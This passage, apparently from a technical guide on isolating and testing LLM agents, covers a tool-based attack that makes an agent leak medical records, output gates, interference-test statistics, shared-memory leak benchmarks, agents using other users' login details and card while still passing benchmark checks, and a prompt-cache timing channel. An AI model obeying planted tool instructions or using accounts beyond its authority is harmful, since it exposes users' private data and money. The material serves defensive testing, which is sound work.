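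They tested the attack on 200 medical records in an agent running GPT-5-mini. The attack extracted 80 per cent of the records when Ben's requests often called the tool, and 47 per cent when they called it only 20 times. In another test, the tool's instruction was saved in long-term memory, and the attack extracted 76.5 per cent after a single call followed by 200 everyday questions in new sessions. On two commercial agent platforms, Dify and Coze, it extracted between 29.5 and 67.5 per cent, depending on the platform and how often Ben's requests called the tool.

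No step in this attack breaks the separation between users. The records leave through a channel that the harness permits, much as the component in Jacob's example hides a message body in the header fields. Defences that depend on a model reading text helped only partly. An instruction not to send private data reduced the extraction rate from 80 to 32.5 per cent, and a model that screened the tool's replies reduced it to 54 per cent.

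Gao and colleagues recommend isolating a user's memories from tools as well as from other users, so that each tool can receive only the kinds of record it is authorised to have. The harness could enforce this whatever the model does. This would keep Ben's medical history from a weather tool, but a booking tool would still have to be given the kind of doctor he wants.

### Why the receiver is the limit

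Complete isolation is possible for agents that never communicate, but most useful agents read text that people and other agents have written. On an aircraft, developers can verify that an application behaves acceptably whatever the messages it receives contain, but nobody can do this for a language model that receives free text.

A 64-byte position message has 2⁵¹² possible values, far too many to test, but an engineer can still check that a display handles all of them. If the display accepts only altitudes between −1,000 and 60,000 feet, it compares the number with two limits, and the engineer can read those few lines of code. A language model has no corresponding lines of code. It computes its response to a sentence from billions of learned numbers, and testers who have tried a million sentences cannot deduce what it will do with the next one.

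One response is to limit the messages a model can receive. If the message from Ben's calendar can contain only eight yes-or-no values, there are 256 possible messages, and a tester can try them all. An outsider also can't write an instruction in eight bits. The model's replies may still vary from run to run, so this argument is weaker than the one for the display.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this idea to the model's output instead of its input. The model may read anything, including hostile text, but a gate outside the model checks each field of the action it proposes. Suppose an agent reads an error log to repair a program. Trusted code can extract a file path from the log, check that it is inside the project, and release it for use only in the "file path" field. Text from the log cannot set the "approved" field, even if it includes the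 word "approved". The agent may copy other text from the log into a comment as evidence, but the harness treats that text as untrusted if another agent reads it later.

For content that does something, such as a program change or a database command, the gate also requires authorisation for that exact effect. It then requires a one-time permission for the action itself, so that hostile text cannot make the agent repeat a legitimate payment. All three authorisations must refer to the same action.

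The agent safely completed 231 of 400 attempts at programming tasks (58 per cent), and no unauthorised field, effect or action got through the gate. The completion rate reflects the difficulty of the tasks as well as the strictness of the gate. Santos-Grueiro does not claim noninterference inside the model. Hostile text can still lead the model to choose the wrong file from those permitted or to write a bad repair, so the quality of its work has to be checked separately.

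Narrow messages take work to design and limit what agents can do. Somebody has to design and review each type of message in advance, as an avionics integrator does with ports, but an agent is useful largely because nobody has to anticipate every request. Ben's calendar can show Ana's agent that he is busy at 15:00, but not that he is willing to move the appointment for something urgent. If the developers add a field for "can be moved", they have to decide who may set it and what it reveals. A free-text comment field would be more convenient, but it would again allow an outsider's instructions to reach the agent.

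Small messages can also add up. An agent that receives 1,000 yes-or-no answers a day from an untrusted source receives 125 bytes, which is enough for a short sentence if its harness combines the answers into text. The harness therefore has to limit the number of messages as well as their size.

Some tasks cannot use narrow messages. If Ana asks her agent to follow the instructions in a document, the agent needs the document's free text. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers considered the same case, with a payment document, and excluded it from the attacks they tried to prevent. A label can record that the document came from outside, but not whether the bill in it is genuine. As with the fuel monitor that sent litres instead of gallons, the remedy is to check the bill against an independent source, such as the supplier's registered account number.

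## Testing agents for interference

Even if a harness enforces which records and tools an agent may use, testers still have to measure whether the agent works equally well when other agents share its memory or model server. They can run the same task with and without a neighbouring agent, as in the avionics tests with a hostile partition. Because an agent may answer the same request differently each time, they have to compare large sets of runs instead of single recordings.

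### A procedure

Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents share a memory store and an account with a model provider. Ana's agent has to add up her travel costs for March from a folder of receipts and save the total in a report. A test of whether Ben's agent interferes could go as follows:

1. Fix the victim task. Write down Ana's request, the receipts, the correct total and the scoring rule before the first run.
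2. Prepare three versions of the neighbour. In the first, Ben's agent is absent and has left no records. In the second, it does ordinary work. In the third, it is faulty: it saves a rule that rounds every amount to the nearest hundred, repeats a failed request in a loop, and leaves Ben's login details in the memory store.
3. Hold everything else constant, including the model version, prompts, tools and settings. Before every run, restore the memory store, files and accounts from the same saved copy, then add whatever the neighbour contributes.
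4. Run the task many times with no neighbour, before Ben's agent has ever run on the system. This is the first clean set.
5. Run all three versions in random order over the same hours, so that a busy model server affects them equally. The runs without a neighbour form a second clean set.
6. Compare the two clean sets with each other. Then compare the benign and faulty sets with the second clean set, looking at results, tool calls, cost and delay.

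The benign and faulty neighbours should save the same number of records, of about the same length. Otherwise a difference in results might come from the amount of text in Ana's context window rather than its content. As in the avionics campaign, the tester should include a run that must fail, for instance one with the rounding rule in Ana's own request.

Restoring the files does not reset the model server. To save time, a provider may keep the key-value cache for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins exactly the same way. Anthropic keeps these caches for five minutes by default, or an hour if the customer chooses. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* describes an extended option that lasts 24 hours. Waiting that long between runs is impractical, but the tester can start every prompt with a different random string to prevent reuse.

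### Variation without a neighbour

Identical requests can produce different answers, partly because other users' load changes the batch size on the server. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026), a study of agents with shared memory, measured this variation. It ran DeepSeek Flash on the same 30 tasks three times, with the same memory and at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose its highest-scoring word. The agent acted in another person's account in 18, 14 and 22 of the tasks. If a tester had changed the neighbour between the last two runs, the rise from 47 to 73 per cent would have looked like interference.

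Selecting only tasks that succeed without a neighbour, as Yang and colleagues did, can also make interference appear where there is none. If an agent completes a task half the time, the task has an even chance of passing a single check. If it passes, it still has an even chance of failing the next run, even without a neighbour. Testers therefore need new runs without a neighbour after they have chosen the tasks.

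The table gives invented results for Ana's task, with 680 runs in each set.

| Set | Correct totals | Calls to Ben's account | Median tokens | 95% of runs finish within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clean | 612 (90.0%) | 0 | 170,000 | 95 s |
| Second clean | 605 (89.0%) | 0 | 171,000 | 97 s |
| Benign neighbour | 602 (88.5%) | 0 | 178,000 | 104 s |
| Faulty neighbour | 571 (84.0%) | 3 | 196,000 | 160 s |

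The clean sets differ by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. If they had differed by five points, the tester would have had to find the cause before continuing. It might have been something a faulty run left behind that the reset missed, or a change the provider made to the service.

With the faulty neighbour, the success rate is five percentage points lower than in the second clean set. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 comparisons. The three calls to Ben's account count as failures, however rare, because Ana's task never requires his account. The longer delay violates strict protection, but not safe protection if Ana can wait five minutes.

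Testing four outcomes with two kinds of neighbour takes eight comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. The tester should name the main outcome in advance or use a stricter threshold for each comparison.

### How many runs

The number of runs depends on how small a fall the tester wants to detect. Suppose the success rate is p₁ without a neighbour and p₂ with one. The usual approximation for the number of independent runs in each set is:

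n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (80 per cent power). For a fall from 90 to 85 per cent:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

| Success rate falls from 90% to | Runs needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 70% | 60 |
| 80% | 200 |
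| 85% | 680 |
| 89% | 14,700 |

The test of Ana's agent has four sets, totalling 2,720 runs. In one of So and colleagues' conditions, the median run with DeepSeek Flash took 170,000 tokens and 60 seconds. At that rate, the whole test would take about 460 million tokens and 45 hours if the runs went one at a time. Running them in parallel is faster, but the runs then become each other's neighbours and may compete for the same rate limit.

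Detecting a large effect takes far fewer runs, especially if the tester uses the same tasks in both sets and looks only at the tasks whose outcome changed. In one of So and colleagues' comparisons, DeepSeek Flash misused another person's account in 9 of 35 tasks when the memory omitted the owner's name, and in none when the memory included it. If the name made no difference, each of the nine changes would be equally likely to go either way, so the probability of all nine going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004.

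If the tester finds no contamination in 3,000 independent runs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the contamination rate. This bound applies only to the kinds of task and neighbour that the tester sampled. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 combinations of task and neighbour, each repeated 100 times. If each combination either always or never causes contamination, the repeats add no information, so the tester has only 30 observations. The upper bound on the share of other combinations that cause contamination is then about 10 per cent.

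### After a model or prompt update

Evidence about an avionics kernel stays valid when an application changes, but when agents share text, a new model needs a new test.

In tests by So and colleagues, an agent's memory contained another person's login details, with or without the owner's name in a tag at the end of the line. The tag reduced misuse from 28 to 0 of 35 tasks with Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. A company that tested its tags with the first model and then switched to the second would lose nearly all the protection.

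A prompt change can do the same. With GPT-5.4, the tag reduced misuse from 28 of 35 tasks to 15. When the researchers then removed the line giving the user's name and contact details from another part of the prompt, misuse was 25 with the tag and 27 without it, although the memory had not changed.

Testers should therefore record the exact model version and every prompt, and repeat the test when either changes. A quick check with 60 runs per set would probably catch a fall from 90 to 70 per cent, but not one from 90 to 85. Running the clean tasks regularly can also reveal unannounced changes by the provider. Only tests of the harness alone, such as whether it adds Ana's identifier to every database query, remain valid after a model update.

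### Tests of shared memory

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested agent systems that several people in an organisation share. Each of its 265 scenarios contains a task and a set of facts, and each fact is labelled with whether the task requires it and which users may know it. To schedule a meeting, for example, an agent needs to know that an employee is busy from 10:00 to 11:00, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. None of the users is hostile, and every task can be completed without revealing anything improperly.

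The researchers ran each scenario three times and looked for leaks in the facts gathered for the answer, in messages between agents and in saved memory. They counted a fact as leaked if this happened in any of the three runs. Across eight models, a single agent that could see everybody's data leaked an average of 36.8 per cent of the inappropriate facts. With a separate agent for each user and no coordinator, the average was 19.0 per cent. With Claude Fable 5.1, separation reduced the rate from 40.3 to 11.4 per cent, but the agents gathered fewer of the facts they needed, and the share of tasks completed correctly fell from 83.3 to 71.1 per cent.

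In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, agents put fewer inappropriate facts into their messages when they had both private and shared memory. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong users' agents or memory rose from 15–28 per cent to 36–50 per cent, depending on the privacy instructions. A tester who checked only the messages would have reported an improvement and missed this increase.

These memory figures count a fact as leaked once it is in a store that the wrong user's agent can read, even if that agent never uses it. So and colleagues measured what happens next. They used AppWorld, a simulated environment with 99 users whose accounts agents can log into, and separated three events:

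P(account changes) = P(exposed) × P(used, if exposed) × P(changes, if used)

"Exposed" means that another person's login details reach the agent's context window. Testing for exposure alone would have greatly overstated the harm. In the main version of the shared store, the harness retrieved somebody else's details for 84.7 per cent of the apps that the tasks required, but DeepSeek Flash used those details in none of 60 tasks when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three when the notes presented them as facts about the current user.

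The researchers then made misuse more likely by replacing the user's login details for one app with another person's, worded as the user's own record. The seven models used these details in 28 to 33 of 35 tasks, compared with none when the agents had no memory. For Claude Sonnet 5, the three factors were 1, 31/35 and 15/31, so the other person's account changed in 15 of 35 tasks, or 43 per cent. The test shows what can go wrong, but its rates don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

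Naming the owner in the same sentence as the login details reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. The name has to be correct, because when the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, one model misused the details in 13 of 35 tasks and another in 19. The harness should therefore take the name from the authenticated session, and still restrict who can retrieve the record.

In 29 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's official check while using another person's account. One agent bought the right earbuds with somebody else's saved card and passed all nine tests. Testers can catch this by logging whose account each tool call uses. Comparing accounts before and after a run also helps, but it misses cases where the agent only reads somebody's email.

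### A timing channel in commercial interfaces

Prompt caching can let one customer affect another's response time. If the provider shares caches between customers, Ana may get a faster answer because Ben recently sent a request with the same beginning as hers. Ana can then infer from the speed that another customer sent a request with that beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested for this at 17 providers in September and October 2024. Their method has the same structure as the procedure for Ana's agent, with delay as the only outcome:

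1. One account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times, so that the server may cache it.
2. A second account sends a prompt with the same first 95 per cent and a different ending. It asks for only one token in reply, so the response time mostly reflects how long the server takes to process the prompt.
3. For comparison, the researchers time prompts that are entirely new.
4. They collect 250 timings of each kind in random order and test whether the two distributions are the same.

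The two groups of reply times were compared using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap, D, between two cumulative distributions. If 60 per cent of the replies in one group and 30 per cent in the other arrive within 0.1 seconds, the gap at that point is 0.3. With 250 timings in each group, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap of at least D in the expected direction is about e^(−250D²).

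A gap counted as significant only if the probability of its arising by chance was below 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.27. This made false alarms extremely unlikely, but the test could miss a small effect. At the usual 5 per cent level, a gap of 0.11 would have been significant.

The audit found caching at eight providers, and seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers in at least one service. Most of the tests cost a few dollars. The researchers could detect whether somebody had recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning, but they could not reconstruct an unknown prompt word by word.

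The audit also missed one cache. DeepSeek's interface reported how many tokens had come from its cache, but the timings showed no significant difference. A negative timing result therefore does not prove that there is no cache, and testers should also check the number of cached tokens where the interface reports it.

Gu and colleagues told the providers what they had found, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. The only provider they named as having made a fix was OpenAI, for its text-embedding service, which converts text into numbers for searching. They did not report which of the other six (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate) had made changes, so a customer who depends on one of those should repeat the audit.

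OpenAI announced in 2024 that it does not share prompt caches between organisations, and its *Prompt Caching 101* says the same. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* also describes caches as isolated between organisations. The audit supports both companies' statements for the chat models it tested, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, where it found caches shared within an organisation but not between organisations.

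That limit does not separate customers whose agents all use one company's account. If Ana and Ben are both customers of such a company, the provider treats them as one organisation and may let them share a cache. The company can run the same audit between two of its customers' agents.

### Errors in the tests

Testers can run a simple check for leaks by putting a marker, such as a unique string of letters, into Ben's data and searching for it in Ana's results. This catches copying but misses changes of meaning. For example, Ben's rounding rule could turn Ana's total from 1,264 into 1,300 without any of his words appearing in her report. Testers should therefore also use tasks with a known correct answer, and choose neighbours whose habits would change that answer in a recognisable way.

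Many outcomes are harder to score than a total, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. In PiSAs, the judges agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 88.7 per cent of decisions. That level of agreement may be enough to compare two systems with high leak rates, but not to measure a rare event.

Suppose contamination occurs in 1 per cent of 3,000 runs, and a judge misses 10 per cent of contaminated runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. It will flag 27 of the 30 contaminated runs and about 149 clean ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged runs will be contaminated. The tester can have people review every flagged run and a random sample of the rest, without telling them which neighbour was present.

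For harms that consist of a specific action, a fixed rule is usually better than a model judge. For example, a program can check whether the agent sent a particular value to a particular address. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found commercial model judges too unreliable for scoring whole agent runs and used such rules instead. People who independently checked 100 cases agreed with the rules in 97. Hostile text in a run can also influence a model judge but not a fixed rule. However, rules catch only the harms that somebody anticipated, so people should still read a sample of the runs.

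Short tests can also miss delayed effects. Ben may save a record in March that does no harm until Ana asks a related question in June. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed harmful changes to agents' saved state through five later sessions with each of five models and found no measurable decay in their effects. With Qwen3, one kind of change caused harm in 44 per cent of trials in the first of these sessions and 42 per cent in the fifth. The saved files stayed the same, so each session began with nearly the same input.

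To find such effects, the tester can run a separate series of sessions without resetting the memory store between them. Ben's agent runs once and stops, while Ana's agent continues with several tasks, including some related to what Ben saved. The tester should also compare the memory store with its original copy after each session, which may reveal an unexpected record before it does harm. Sessions in the same series are not independent, so the tester has to count series instead of runs when calculating the sample size. With five of Ana's sessions in each series, 680 independent series require 3,400 runs of her agent in every set.
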